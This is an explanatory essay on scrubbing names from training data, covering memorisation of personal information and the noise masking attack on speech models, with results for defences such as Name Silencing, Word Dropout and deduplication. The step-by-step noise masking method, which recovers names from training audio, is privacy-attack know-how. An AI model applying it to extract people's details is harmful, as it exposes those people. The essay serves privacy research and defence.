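# Removing sensitive names from training data before pretraining, and why some still leak

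## How models memorise names and what removing them beforehand means

To protect privacy, developers search a language or speech model's training data for people's names and delete, mask or replace them before training. They do this because models can reproduce parts of their training data, including parts that identify someone. *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models* (Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang, 2024) gives an example. A speech model trains on a recording in which someone says that a named man has Lyme disease. Later, a stranger plays the model the same sentence with noise over the name, "Mister NOISE has Lyme disease", and the transcript sometimes includes the man's real name in place of the noise. Researchers call this noise masking. Text models have the same weakness and can reveal a name in response to a typed prompt.

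The man's name gets into the model during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*, describe the usual material as very large text collections, barely curated and often scraped from the internet. Fine-tuning comes afterwards, on a smaller dataset for a particular use. A text model that writes from left to right spends pretraining on one exercise, predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. For a passage $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make this quantity small:

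$$-\log \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. Ishihara (2023), in *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models*, notes that this can be seen as memorising the flow of sentences in the training data. Much of what the model learns is general, such as that "disease" often follows "Lyme". But no general rule predicts which surname follows "Mister" in a particular letter, so the surest way for the model to get that token right is to memorise it.

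Memorisation is a model's capacity to reproduce specific content from its training data, and extraction means getting that content out by querying the model. In 2023 researchers spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 verbatim passages of training data, some containing real people's names, email addresses and phone numbers, according to Vice's *ChatGPT Can Reveal Personal Information From Real People, Google Researchers Show*. People still complain that chatbots reveal their personal details, as in Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), but a chatbot that can search the web may have looked those details up, which cleaning the training data would not prevent.

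### Testing whether a model has memorised a name

The standard test gives the model the words that stood before a name in the training data and checks whether its most likely continuation is that name. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, put it formally. If $c$ is the true preceding text and $s$ a name of $N$ tokens, the name is extractable when

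$$s = \arg\max_{s' : |s'| = N} f_\theta(s' \mid c)$$

that is, when no other string of the same length is more probable. In practice they approximate this by letting the model pick its likeliest token at each step. They mostly supplied 50 tokens of context, and in a stronger version of the test they added the first letter of the name.

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran much the same test on Pythia, a family of models whose pretraining corpus is public. They tested 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, but no names, and gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of these items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%.

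A correct completion doesn't always show that a model memorised the answer, because the prompt may give it away. For example, a person's name and employer are often enough to guess their email address. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored this overlap from 0 to 1, according to how much of the target already appeared in the prompt. Their largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses correctly. The overlap averaged 0.90 in those successes and 0.50 in the failures, and when they counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. They conclude that earlier work overstated the privacy risk. That is probably right, but cues in the prompt cannot explain the whole gap between the two studies. The larger Pythia models got nearly 20% of email addresses right, against about 1% here even with the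 high-overlap prompts included, so differences between the models and corpora must matter too.

A model can complete a name correctly without having memorised it. Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, correctly completed 51 names in the private hospital records that Szep and colleagues used, before it had trained on any of the records. Presumably each name was common or had appeared a few lines earlier. Any count of "leaked" names therefore needs to be compared with the count from a model that was not trained on the data.

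Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the secrets themselves. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted invented biographies into a pretraining corpus and randomly chose how often each one appeared, from never to 256 times. When a biography appeared 16 times among 100 billion tokens, a model with 8 billion parameters filled in missing facts about the person with close to 100% accuracy, provided the questioner already knew most of the others. Accuracy dropped considerably when the questioner had only the name. The experiment closest to the Lyme disease case tested whether the model could identify someone from a description. Given a persona and ten candidate usernames, the model picked the right one at most 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and that best result was for chats repeated 64 times. Models memorised text less strongly when the same number of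 copies appeared in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. In a smaller model, memory of biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end.

Repetition may matter less in fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues studied German discharge summaries and found that how often an item of personal information occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it.

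In an older study, *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an early model that fills in blanks, on intensive-care notes and then tried, with little success, to recover patients' illnesses from their names. Their fill-in-the-blank queries scored 0.614 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while ignoring the name and ranking illnesses by how common they were scored 0.926. Only 0.3% of sentences in the notes gave a patient's last name, which may explain much of the failure, although adding the name to every sentence barely helped. The result is weak evidence about today's far larger models that generate text.

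### Forms of sanitisation

Sanitisation means finding sensitive content in a dataset and deleting, masking or replacing it before training. The methods differ mainly in how much other text they remove along with the name.

The bluntest way to remove a name is to drop the whole document or recording that contains it. Jagielski and colleagues did this with speech, discarding every utterance whose transcript contained a name after a title such as "mister". Nothing in a discarded recording can leak, including details that would identify the person without the name. But this method also discards the harmless material around the name, which is nearly everything in a long web page that contains only one.

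Masking replaces a name with a placeholder, or with silence in audio, and keeps the rest of the sentence. From a masked sentence about someone's Lyme disease, a model can still learn how people talk about the illness. But the illness, town and date also remain, and together they may identify the person. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient whose online posts include a photograph from a sleep laboratory. A model trained on notes without direct identifiers returns text that closely matches her record, and someone can use her posts to link that text to her.

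A developer can instead replace each name with a surrogate, an invented but realistic name. Lehman and colleagues did this with MIMIC-III, a research collection of hospital notes whose curators had replaced patients' names with placeholders. They filled the placeholders with first and last names drawn at random from US government lists. Surrogates keep the text natural, and a real name that the detector missed no longer stands out as the only one on the page. But an invented name may belong to a real person, and a model that memorises the altered sentence can then link that person to Lyme disease they never had.

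The last option leaves the name in the text but skips it when computing the training loss, so the model reads the name but isn't trained to produce it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared this with swapping the unwanted tokens for a hidden marker and with dropping whole documents, though they were trying to remove medical knowledge, not names. They note that skipping the loss keeps the context coherent but may let the model form some internal representation of the tokens it is meant not to learn. If the token is a name, the model still trains on the words that follow "Mister Reed has", so a query that includes the name could lead the model to reveal his illness.

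A model may sometimes leak names that appeared only in its input during training. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models on hospital records in which the text the model had to produce never contained names. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, correct completions in the first-letter test rose from 25 to 91, though the number of different names stayed at 15. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, correct completions fell from 83 to 48. The evidence is therefore mixed, but a cautious developer would not rely on keeping names out of the text the model is trained to produce as a way to prevent leaks.

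Rathi and Radford found that removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as dropping whole documents, while doing less harm to neighbouring subjects such as biology. Their largest model trained with tokens removed handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th. In one respect, the advantage of removing tokens ought to be even larger for names, since a name is usually two or three tokens in a page of unrelated text.

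### Recall and precision

All of these methods depend on a detector. Suppose a corpus contains 100 sensitive names and the detector marks 110 words, 95 of which are among those names. Its recall, the share of sensitive names that it finds, is 95%, and the five names it misses remain in the training data. Its precision, the share of marked words that are sensitive names, is 95 out of 110, or about 86%. The other 15 words are false alarms. Surnames that are also ordinary words cause many false alarms. In MIMIC-III, Lehman and colleagues counted 220,782 notes that mentioned a patient's last name, and a further 18,345 apparent mentions that were only words such as "young".

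A developer can usually raise recall by accepting lower precision. A detector that flags anything faintly suspicious may mark 200 words and catch 99 of the names. This is normally the right choice for privacy, because a leaked name may do far more harm than a wrongly removed word. Rathi and Radford found that even poor classifiers worked well for removing medical knowledge with a lower threshold and enough computing power for pretraining. The threshold that best balances precision and recall can miss a lot of text; in *DETER* (2026), which also targets medical text, it would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus.

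High recall is also less reassuring when a name occurs more than once. If a detector catches each mention with 95% probability, independently of the rest, the chance that it catches all 20 mentions of one person is $0.95^{20}$, about 36%. Real misses are not independent, however. A detector that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it every time, which leaves a few people almost unprotected even when average recall is high. Partial removal still has some value. Wei and colleagues found that memorisation grows with repetition, so cutting 20 mentions to one should lower the risk considerably, though not necessarily to zero, since models can memorise text that appears only once in the training data.

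### The case for acting before training

If a name never entered training, it is not in the weights, so no query can extract it and an attacker can at best guess it. Measures applied after training start from a worse position because the model has already memorised the name. For example, blocking certain outputs may stop known disclosures, but Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that this leaves the memorised text in the parameters, where repeated or varied questioning may reach it.

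The difference matters most when a developer releases the weights for download. Anyone can then run the model without the blocks, question it without limit or fine-tune it further, and the developer cannot take it back. Removal before pretraining still works in this case. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times better than models treated with a leading unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. They again filtered medical knowledge, but the reasoning should also apply to names. The main alternative at the training stage is differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one training example can affect the model and needs no list of names. It tends to reduce accuracy and require more computing power.

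The argument covers only data that someone has actually cleaned. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital model pretrained on notes without identifiers, then fine-tuned on discharge summaries that still had them. While a doctor writes up one patient, the model inserts another patient's name. A developer's claim to have removed names may also be false. In January 2021 Scatter Lab, the South Korean maker of the chatbot Iruda, said it had already removed names from its users' messages (Asia Business Daily, *"Irooda Personal Information Leak... Data Must Be Disposed" Petition*). That April the regulator found that the company had trained on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 people without deleting or encrypting names at all (Asia Business Daily, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*).

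Even an honest and careful developer faces three difficulties, one of which is knowing what is sensitive. A novelist's name is harmless on a book page but sensitive in a clinic's letter, so the name alone does not show whether it should be removed. Ishihara, citing earlier work, concludes that sanitisation suits only personal information that is well defined and does not depend on context.

The developer then has to find the names at scale. Unlike email addresses, names follow no fixed pattern, so simple search rules cannot pick them out. Finding them requires a trained model, which Subramani and colleagues consider too slow to run over a whole pretraining corpus.

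The remaining difficulty is that filtering can miss names. When Jagielski and colleagues tried to remove every titled name from their speech data, the model still produced a few. They suspect that their filter overlooked some names and that the automatic transcripts it relied on got others wrong.

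## Silencing names in transcribed speech

If recordings come with accurate transcripts, a developer can search the text for names and silence the moments in the audio where someone says them. Amid, Thakkar and colleagues tried this in *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2022), using an automatic speech recognition (ASR) model, which turns recorded speech into text. To measure leaks, they invented noise masking, the attack in the Lyme disease example. It needs no access to the model's weights, and to their knowledge it was the first method for extracting training data from a trained ASR model.

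They trained the model on LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of read English that, according to its host OpenSLR, comes from LibriVox audiobooks. The model was the largest version of Conformer, with about 119 million parameters. Gulati, Qin and colleagues introduced the design in *Conformer* (2020). They used character names in place of sensitive names because audiobooks contain no private conversations.

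### Noise masking step by step

The attacker first guesses something about the training data, in this case that "mister" often comes just before a name in English books. They then need sentences that fit the guess. Amid and colleagues found about 9,600 in the training transcripts and 111 in the transcripts that LibriSpeech reserves for testing. One example begins "mister soames was somehow".

To find the name in the recording, they used a second speech model to determine from the audio and its transcript when each word started and ended. They replaced the word after "mister" with silence, car noise, café chatter, music, kitchen noise or a podcast, and extended the replacement by 100 milliseconds on each side to remove any trace of the name's sound. Then they ran the Conformer on the altered recording. It transcribed the example sentence as "mister havisham was somehow", filling the gap with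 a different name from the training data.

Exact-name accuracy is how often the model wrote the name that was originally there. Any-name accuracy is how often it wrote any of the 3,622 names that followed a title in the training transcripts, whether or not it was the right one. With silence in the gap, exact-name accuracy on the training recordings was 11.8%, or roughly 1,100 sentences, and any-name accuracy was 55.2%. The other five noises averaged 7.9% exact-name accuracy and 52.2% any-name accuracy.

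The any-name figure is weak evidence of memorisation because it was almost as high, at 49.1%, for the test sentences, which the model had not trained on. The model had learned that a name follows "mister" and usually supplied one it had learned. In the Lyme disease example, this would mostly attribute the illness to the wrong man, which is also harmful but does not reveal the patient.

Exact-name accuracy is more informative, since it dropped to 0.9% on the test sentences, meaning the model got the name right in about one sentence. The model may have already known the character in that sentence. *UserLibri* (Breiner, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2022) reports that no speaker appears in both the training and test recordings, but that 87 of the 99 books behind the test recordings also supplied training recordings.

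The 11.8% also depends on having the original speaker's recordings and the length of each name, which a real attacker would often lack. When a synthetic voice read the training sentences in place of the original speaker, exact-name accuracy under silence fell to 1.6%. The length helps because a longer name leaves a longer silence. With gaps of a fixed length, from 0.1 to 1.5 seconds, exact-name accuracy on the original recordings was between 6.0% and 6.5%. With car noise instead of silence, it was 7.3% when the noise lasted as long as the name and 0.9% when it lasted 0.1 seconds. Amid and colleagues did not combine a synthetic voice with a fixed gap, but an attacker who had neither the recordings nor the length of the name would presumably do even worse.

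Fictional characters' names are also easier to memorise than those of most private people, because novels repeat them so often. Breiner and colleagues counted "Beale" 340 times in the text of one LibriSpeech book. The recordings cover only part of each book, but someone whose name comes up once in a thousand hours of phone calls is still probably at less risk than these figures suggest. Long training may also have raised the figures. Jagielski and colleagues, who later extended the attack to models pretrained on audio alone, think the Conformer's roughly 100,000 training steps allowed much more memorisation than their own shorter runs. But Amid and colleagues point out that better-designed noises could only make the attack stronger.

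### Why a speech model writes a name into silence

Ordinary ASR training rewards a model for filling gaps in the audio rather than leaving them empty. The recipe of Gulati and colleagues, which Amid and colleagues followed, blanks out up to ten short stretches of each recording but leaves the transcript whole, so the model has to work out some words from the words around them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Mask for Transformer based End-to-End Speech Recognition*, went further and hid the audio of entire words while still requiring the model to write them. This cut their base model's word error rate from 9.0% to 7.4% on the harder of LibriSpeech's two test sets. Gap-filling is useful when noise covers an ordinary word, but when the silence follows "mister", the model is likely to write a name.

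Newer speech models also output words that nobody spoke. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, played about 301,000 clips without speech to Whisper, a widely used ASR model from OpenAI, and it produced text for 40.3% of them. Its most common outputs included "thanks for watching" and a credit naming a transcriber, which they trace to training on video transcripts. The transcriber's name appeared without any attack, and cleaning the training data could have prevented that. *When Helpful Context Leaks* (Züfle and Niehues, 2026) describes a leak that such cleaning would not prevent, in which a model transcribes the spoken word "Texas" as "Nexus", the name of a confidential project in its prompt.

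### Name Silencing

Amid and colleagues call the direct defence Name Silencing. It removes every name that follows a title such as "mister" or "miss" in the training transcripts and replaces the matching audio with silence. They trained a new Conformer on the altered corpus and repeated the attack.

Exact-name accuracy fell to zero for every noise, on both training and test sentences, with both real and synthetic voices. Any-name accuracy on the training recordings was 0.5% under silence and averaged 0.7% under the other noises. The highest average in any setting was 1.3%. Under silence, the model produced 33 different names across all the training sentences, down from 457. Amid and colleagues suggest that these names came from places where a name had no title in front of it, which the filter left unchanged.

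Name Silencing seemed to make transcription only slightly less accurate. Researchers usually judge an ASR model by its word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Name Silencing raised the WER from 2.0% to 2.1% on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings and from 4.5% to 4.6% on the harder ones.

However, WER can hide a serious loss because it counts a missed name the same as a missed "the". Rajasekhar, Pohlhausen and colleagues (2026) make this point about attacks on deliberately blurred recordings in *Is Word Error Rate Enough?*. After they trained the attacking model further on similar speeches, its recognition of names, places, dates and similar items rose from 38% to 63%, while its recognition of other words rose only from 59% to 68%.

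Flechl, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end speech recognition modeling from de-identified data*, measured the loss directly. They took about 1,000 hours of medical conversations with personal information marked by hand, deleted that information from the transcripts and silenced it in the audio. WER rose only from 11.8% to 12.1%, which is unsurprising because personal information made up 1.4% of the words. But the model's F1 score for common first names, which combines precision and recall, fell from 77% to 21%. Putting surrogates into the transcripts and having a synthetic voice read the affected passages raised it to 59%. Amid and colleagues did not report how well their model recognised names that it could hear. It probably lost less, because it still trained on names without titles, but a flat WER doesn't show that. A hospital that needs patients' names in its transcripts would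 have to test name recognition separately.

Amid and colleagues describe Name Silencing as an upper bound on the protection one could hope for from a model of similar accuracy. They knew that the attack puts noise over names after "mister", and they designed the filter to delete names after "mister" and other titles. A defence built without that knowledge could at best equal it.

The bound applies only to this attack, though. A character called "mister soames" on one page may be just "soames" on the next, and the second mention stayed in the training data. Nobody tried masking the name in a phrase such as "said soames". The zero is therefore good evidence that a model does not reproduce names where a developer has deleted them, but it is no evidence about the mentions that remained.

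Names were also unusually easy to filter in LibriSpeech. The speakers were reading from published books, so the transcripts are based on printed text, and a search for "mister" finds nearly every name that follows the word. Callers to a helpline often give a name with no title, and their words have no printed source to check against. Even with perfect transcripts, a developer has to know in advance what kind of information to look for and how people phrase it. Amid and colleagues acknowledge that email addresses would need a different filter and that building one for every kind of sensitive detail may be infeasible.

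### Defences that need no knowledge of names

For that reason they also tested a general method, Word Dropout, which removes one randomly chosen word from each training transcript and silences it in the audio. Most names stay in the data. Word Dropout is meant to undo the gap-filling, because a model trained on many silent gaps with no matching text should learn to write nothing for silence.

Silencing the names worked almost as well as deleting them when the model was tested with silence in the gap, with exact-name accuracy of 0.1%. It failed with other noises, where exact-name accuracy averaged 11.9%, higher than the untreated model's 7.9%, and reached 17.0% with music. The names were still in the model, but silence no longer triggered them. A developer who tested such a model only with silence would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

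The same caution applies to Name Silencing, since that model also trained on silent gaps, all of them just after a title. Its zero under silence could be partly because it learned to skip such gaps. Its zero under the other five noises is much stronger evidence that deleting the names mattered, because training on silent gaps did not protect Word Dropout under those noises.

Amid and colleagues then tried multistyle training (MTR), a common technique, by mixing background noise into a fifth of the training audio. MTR alone made the leak worse, perhaps because it trains a model to produce words despite noise. Combining it with Word Dropout gave some protection against every noise tested. The table gives the results for the training recordings, with exact-name accuracy before any-name accuracy, and WER on the clean test set before WER on the harder one.

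| Training method | Silence in the gap | Other noises, average | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.8% / 55.2% | 7.9% / 52.2% | 2.0% / 4.5% |
| Name Silencing | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.7% | 2.1% / 4.6% |
| MTR | 12.2% / 49.4% | 13.5% / 56.6% | 2.0% / 4.4% |
| Word Dropout | 0.1% / 1.0% | 11.9% / 56.4% | 2.1% / 4.5% |
| Word Dropout and MTR | 0.3% / 1.6% | 5.9% / 21.1% | 2.1% / 4.6% |

Amid and colleagues call the combined protection substantial, which is fair for any-name accuracy. That fell by more than half under the other noises, but exact-name accuracy, the better measure of memorisation, fell by only about a quarter. With podcast noise, the model still produced 558 different names, compared with 595 from the untreated model. Deleting the names gives far more protection if a developer can identify them in advance.

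Another general approach limits how much any one recording can change the model. Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, tested it with a different kind of audit, because they considered noise masking proven only for common, structured patterns such as a title and a name. They planted recordings in which a synthetic voice read seven random words at four times normal speed. Models that had not trained on these recordings could hardly transcribe them at all, so an accurate transcript was a sign of memorisation. They ranked each planted recording by accuracy among $N = 20{,}000$ similar recordings that the model had never heard, and computed its exposure from its rank $r$:

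$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 r$$

The most accurately transcribed recording has rank 1 and the maximum exposure, about 14.3. A recording in the middle of the ranking, where an unmemorised one would typically fall, has an exposure of 1. When a planted recording appeared 16 times in the fine-tuning data of a model with 600 million parameters, its exposure almost always reached the maximum.

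Amid and colleagues defended against this with gradient clipping. Each training example produces a gradient, a set of changes to the model's weights, and clipping shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed size. This reduced exposure to about 1, even for recordings that appeared 16 times. WER rose only from 4.00% to 4.09%, but training ran at less than half the speed. Clipping the average gradient of four examples at a time avoided the slowdown and slightly improved WER, to 3.87%, but protected the most repeated recordings less well. Clipping is one part of differential privacy, but gives no mathematical guarantee by itself. The comparison left out differential privacy because it is demanding to use with large models.

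Clipping applies the same limit to every recording, so it doesn't require knowing which names to protect or where they occur. However, Wang, Thakkar and Mathews planted strings of random words rather than names, and at most 16 copies of each. A model could still learn a name that recurs in hundreds of different recordings, because many small changes, each within the limit, could add up.

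## Filtering names out of untranscribed speech

Name Silencing depends on accurate transcripts, which most recorded speech lacks. Many developers therefore pretrain speech models on audio alone and use transcripts only for fine-tuning. To remove names from that audio, they first have to transcribe it with speech recognition software, which makes mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues at Google tested how well removal works with these imperfect transcripts.

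Their corpus was Libri-Light, about 60,000 hours of English audiobooks without transcripts. Kahn, Rivière and colleagues collected it from LibriVox, which is also the source of LibriSpeech (*Libri-Light*, 2019).

### Memorising a name from sound alone

The model was an encoder, which turns audio into lists of numbers and cannot write words. It had 600 million parameters, about five times as many as the Conformer that Amid and colleagues attacked. Jagielski and colleagues pretrained it with BEST-RQ, which uses a fixed random rule to sort every short slice of audio into one of 8,192 classes. The method hides stretches of each recording and trains the encoder to predict the class of each hidden slice from the surrounding sound. This training uses no text. But if the hidden stretch is the surname after "mister", the surrounding words rarely determine how it sounds, so the encoder does best if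 it has memorised the name.

An attacker who has the encoder must first train it to output text. Jagielski and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on transcribed speech for 10,000 steps to turn it into an ASR model, then attacked it with noise masking. The attack matters most for developers who release an encoder for others to fine-tune. Fine-tuning also makes the attack harder, because models tend to forget some of their earlier training data as they learn from new data.

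### Tracing a name to pretraining

The model was fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, which shares recordings with LibriLight. If the fine-tuning data includes the transcript "mister soames was somehow", the model may write "soames" because of that transcript, and the result would not be evidence about pretraining.

They therefore made LS-NoName, a version of LibriSpeech without titled names. They searched the transcripts for "mister", "miss" and "misses" and dropped every recording in which an uncommon word came next. This rule kept phrases such as "miss the train". They then attacked about 1,000 of the dropped recordings.

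After fine-tuning on all of LibriSpeech, exact-name accuracy was 2.7% on the clean recordings and 2.6% on the harder ones. After fine-tuning on LS-NoName, it was 1.6% and 1.5%, so about two-fifths of the apparent leak depended on the fine-tuning data. A model can learn a lot about names during fine-tuning. In the blurred-speech tests by Rajasekhar and colleagues, 14.5 hours of fine-tuning data raised recognition of names and similar items that appeared only in that data from 13% to 46%. Recognition of items that had also appeared in the earlier training data rose only from 60% to 62%.

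LS-NoName still contains names without titles. A model fine-tuned on "said soames" could later write "soames" after "mister", so Jagielski and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that any titled name the model recovers must come from pretraining. Their removal experiment removes most of this doubt, because a model pretrained on data with names removed and then fine-tuned on LS-NoName recovered almost none of the names.

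Even without any defence, few names leaked. With silence in the gap, the model fine-tuned on LS-NoName recovered 1.1% of names in the clean recordings and 1.0% in the harder ones, compared with 11.8% for the Conformer that Amid and colleagues had trained on transcripts. With noise in the gap, it recovered 1.6% and 1.5%, under a generous rule that counts a success if any of five noisy versions of a sentence produces the right name. An attacker can improve the odds by ignoring transcripts in which the model left the gap empty. With silence in the gap, the right name then appeared in 8.5% of the remaining clean sentences and 7.6% of the harder ones.

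### Removing the names

Jagielski and colleagues transcribed all of LibriLight with an ASR model and searched the transcripts in much the same way as for LS-NoName. They dropped every recording whose transcript contained a titled name, pretrained a new encoder on the rest and repeated the attack.

They also tested three defences that leave most names in the data. The first inserted short silences into the pretraining audio, and the second mixed in background noise (MTR). The third, deduplication, removed the most frequently repeated three- to five-word phrases until a set share of the dataset was gone. The table gives results with noise in the gap, first for the clean recordings and then for the harder ones. WER is for LibriSpeech's harder test set.

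| Change to the pretraining data | Exact name | Any name | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% / 1.5% | 10.8% / 13.8% | 4.0% |
| Titled names removed | 0% / 0.3% | 10.0% / 12.0% | 4.4% |
| Silences | 2.9% / 1.3% | 13.5% / 14.5% | 4.0% |
| MTR | 0.4% / 0.4% | 12.7% / 13.6% | 4.6% |
| Silences and MTR | 0.1% / 0.3% | 13.8% / 14.8% | 4.0% |
| Repeated 3-word phrases, 35% of data | 0.6% / 1.1% | 10.4% / 14.1% | 4.0% |
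| Repeated 4-word phrases, 5% of data | 1.4% / 0.5% | 12.3% / 14.1% | 3.8% |
| Repeated 4-word phrases, 10% of data | 2.3% / 1.3% | 13.2% / 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Repeated 5-word phrases, 5% of data | 1.6% / 1.3% | 9.8% / 13.5% | 4.0% |

Removal eliminated most of the exact-name leak, but the counts behind these percentages are small. With about 1,000 attacked sentences, the untreated model recovered roughly 15 names. The 0.3% that remained after removal is at most three names, and perhaps only one. A fall from 15 to three or fewer is unlikely to be luck, but removal differs from the other strong defences by only a few sentences.

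Removing the names may not explain all of the drop in leakage, because the new encoder also performed slightly worse, and weaker encoders leak less. Its WER was 4.4%, a tenth higher than the untreated model's. When Jagielski and colleagues changed one BEST-RQ setting so that WER rose from 4.0% to 4.6%, exact-name accuracy under silence fell to 0.1%. An encoder pretrained for 20,000 steps instead of a million also leaked very little, with accuracy of 0.1% and 0.2%, but its WER was 8.7%.

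Two other results suggest that removing the names was still the main cause. The sanitised model wrote some name in the gap almost as often as before, so it had not simply stopped filling gaps. The model that lost 35% of its data to deduplication still recovered 0.6% and 1.1% of names. A better comparison would be an encoder that had lost the same amount of audio containing no names, but the study did not include one.

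The higher WER is also hard to interpret. MTR alone raised WER to 4.6%, but MTR with silences left it at 4.0%, which suggests that WER varied between pretraining runs for reasons unrelated to the defence. Jagielski and colleagues don't report how much audio the name filter removed, so it's unclear whether losing data explains the extra errors.

### How a name gets past the filter

Jagielski and colleagues only suspect that filter or transcript errors caused the remaining leaks, because they did not trace the leaked names to particular recordings. But their method could leave names in the training data in several ways.

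The ASR software may transcribe a name incorrectly, but the filter can still catch it. If "mister soames" becomes "mister somes", the second word is still uncommon, so the filter drops the recording. If it becomes "mister some", the filter keeps the recording because "some" is a common word. A surname that is also a common word, such as Young or Brown, could get past the filter even if the transcript is perfect. The experiment would not reveal that leak, because Jagielski and colleagues used the same rule to choose which sentences to attack.

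The software may also transcribe the title incorrectly. If "mister soames" comes out as "missed her soames", the search finds no title and the recording stays in the data, even though the name is spelled correctly. The same happens if the software writes "missus" and the search only looks for "misses".

Finally, as with Name Silencing, a name survives if the speaker uses no title with it, or uses one that isn't on the list, such as "doctor", unless the same recording also contains a name with a listed title.

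In each case the recording stays in the corpus with the name clearly audible. The encoder trains on the audio, so an error in the transcript affects only the filter. With transcribed speech, the model also trains on the transcript, so a misspelled name there would at least make the correct spelling harder to learn.

Researchers could measure how many names the filter missed by searching for titled names in both the automatic transcripts and the books being read, then comparing the results. In *Libriheavy*, Kang, Yang and colleagues (2023) matched about 50,000 hours of LibriLight to the text of the books volunteers were reading. A count based on these matches would probably be too low, because Kang and colleagues excluded passages where the recording did not match the book, and ASR software may do especially badly on some of those. Jagielski and colleagues report no such comparison.

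### Whether any name counts as a leak

Removing names hardly changed how often the model wrote a name, whether right or wrong. This rate, called any-name accuracy, fell from 10.8% to 10.0% on the clean recordings and from 13.8% to 12.0% on the harder ones. Jagielski and colleagues count any name the model writes as leaked private information, even if it belongs to someone else.

A model may write "smith" after "mister" because Smith is a common surname, so a correct name doesn't by itself show that the model memorized it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends comparing how often extraction succeeds on training data with how often it succeeds on similar data the model never saw.

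The LibriSpeech test sentences provide such a comparison, but they are very few. The reported percentages are consistent with 35 clean sentences and 54 harder ones. The untreated model's any-name accuracy of 2.9% and 1.9% would then be one name in each group, and the sanitised model's 8.6% and 3.7% would be three names and two. These counts are too small to show that removing names made the model write more of them. Pooling all nine models in the table gives a rate of about 6% on test sentences, roughly half the rate on training sentences.

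Even that gap is weak evidence of memorisation, because LibriSpeech's training and test recordings differ in other ways. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) trained a simple classifier that used acoustic features such as pitch and loudness to tell the two sets apart, without a speech model. It scored 99.8 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A speech model could therefore treat the two sets differently simply because they sound different.

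It is better to compare models pretrained with and without titled names on the same sentences. By that measure, most outputs containing a name do not depend on titled names in the pretraining audio. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the model may be repeating names that appeared in that audio without titles. Some may also come from untitled names in LS-NoName, in which case the attacker would only be recovering names from the fine-tuning data. Checking each output against the LS-NoName transcripts would help separate these two sources, but they report no such check.

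Some wrong names could still do harm. If a hospital had pretrained the encoder on patients' calls, a rare surname in the output might reveal that someone with that name was a patient, even if the model attached it to the wrong illness. The any-name figure also includes common surnames, which would reveal almost nothing, so it does not measure how much private information remained.

Name Silencing reduced any-name accuracy much further, perhaps partly because it also trained the model to skip gaps after titles, which dropping whole recordings does not do.

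### Defences that leave the names in

Combining silences with MTR worked about as well as removal, with exact-name accuracy of 0.1% and 0.3% and no increase in WER. It doesn't require developers to find any names, so on these figures alone it looks like the better choice.

However, the encoder may still have memorised the names, and an attacker who can fine-tune it may be able to undo the protection. Silences alone gave no clear protection, even when the attacker also used silence. Jagielski and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the model forget how it had learned to treat silent gaps. Further training might weaken the combined defence too, so removing the names is safer for an encoder that others will download, as long as the filter catches them.

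Deduplication performed much worse. It targets repeated text because models memorise such text more readily. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction rises sharply with repetition, although the number of repetitions needed varies widely between models and training runs. But the phrases that recur most in a large set of novels are mostly ordinary ones such as "out of the". A name can occur often enough for a model to memorise it and still be far less common than those phrases.

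Removing repeated three-word phrases took out 35% of the dataset but only 1% or 5% of the phrases that contained names; Jagielski and colleagues report both figures. When they removed longer repeated phrases instead, exact-name accuracy was sometimes higher than with no defence, though the difference may be chance. Kahn and colleagues had already removed the most obvious repetition from LibriLight by setting aside 4,500 hours of likely duplicate books.

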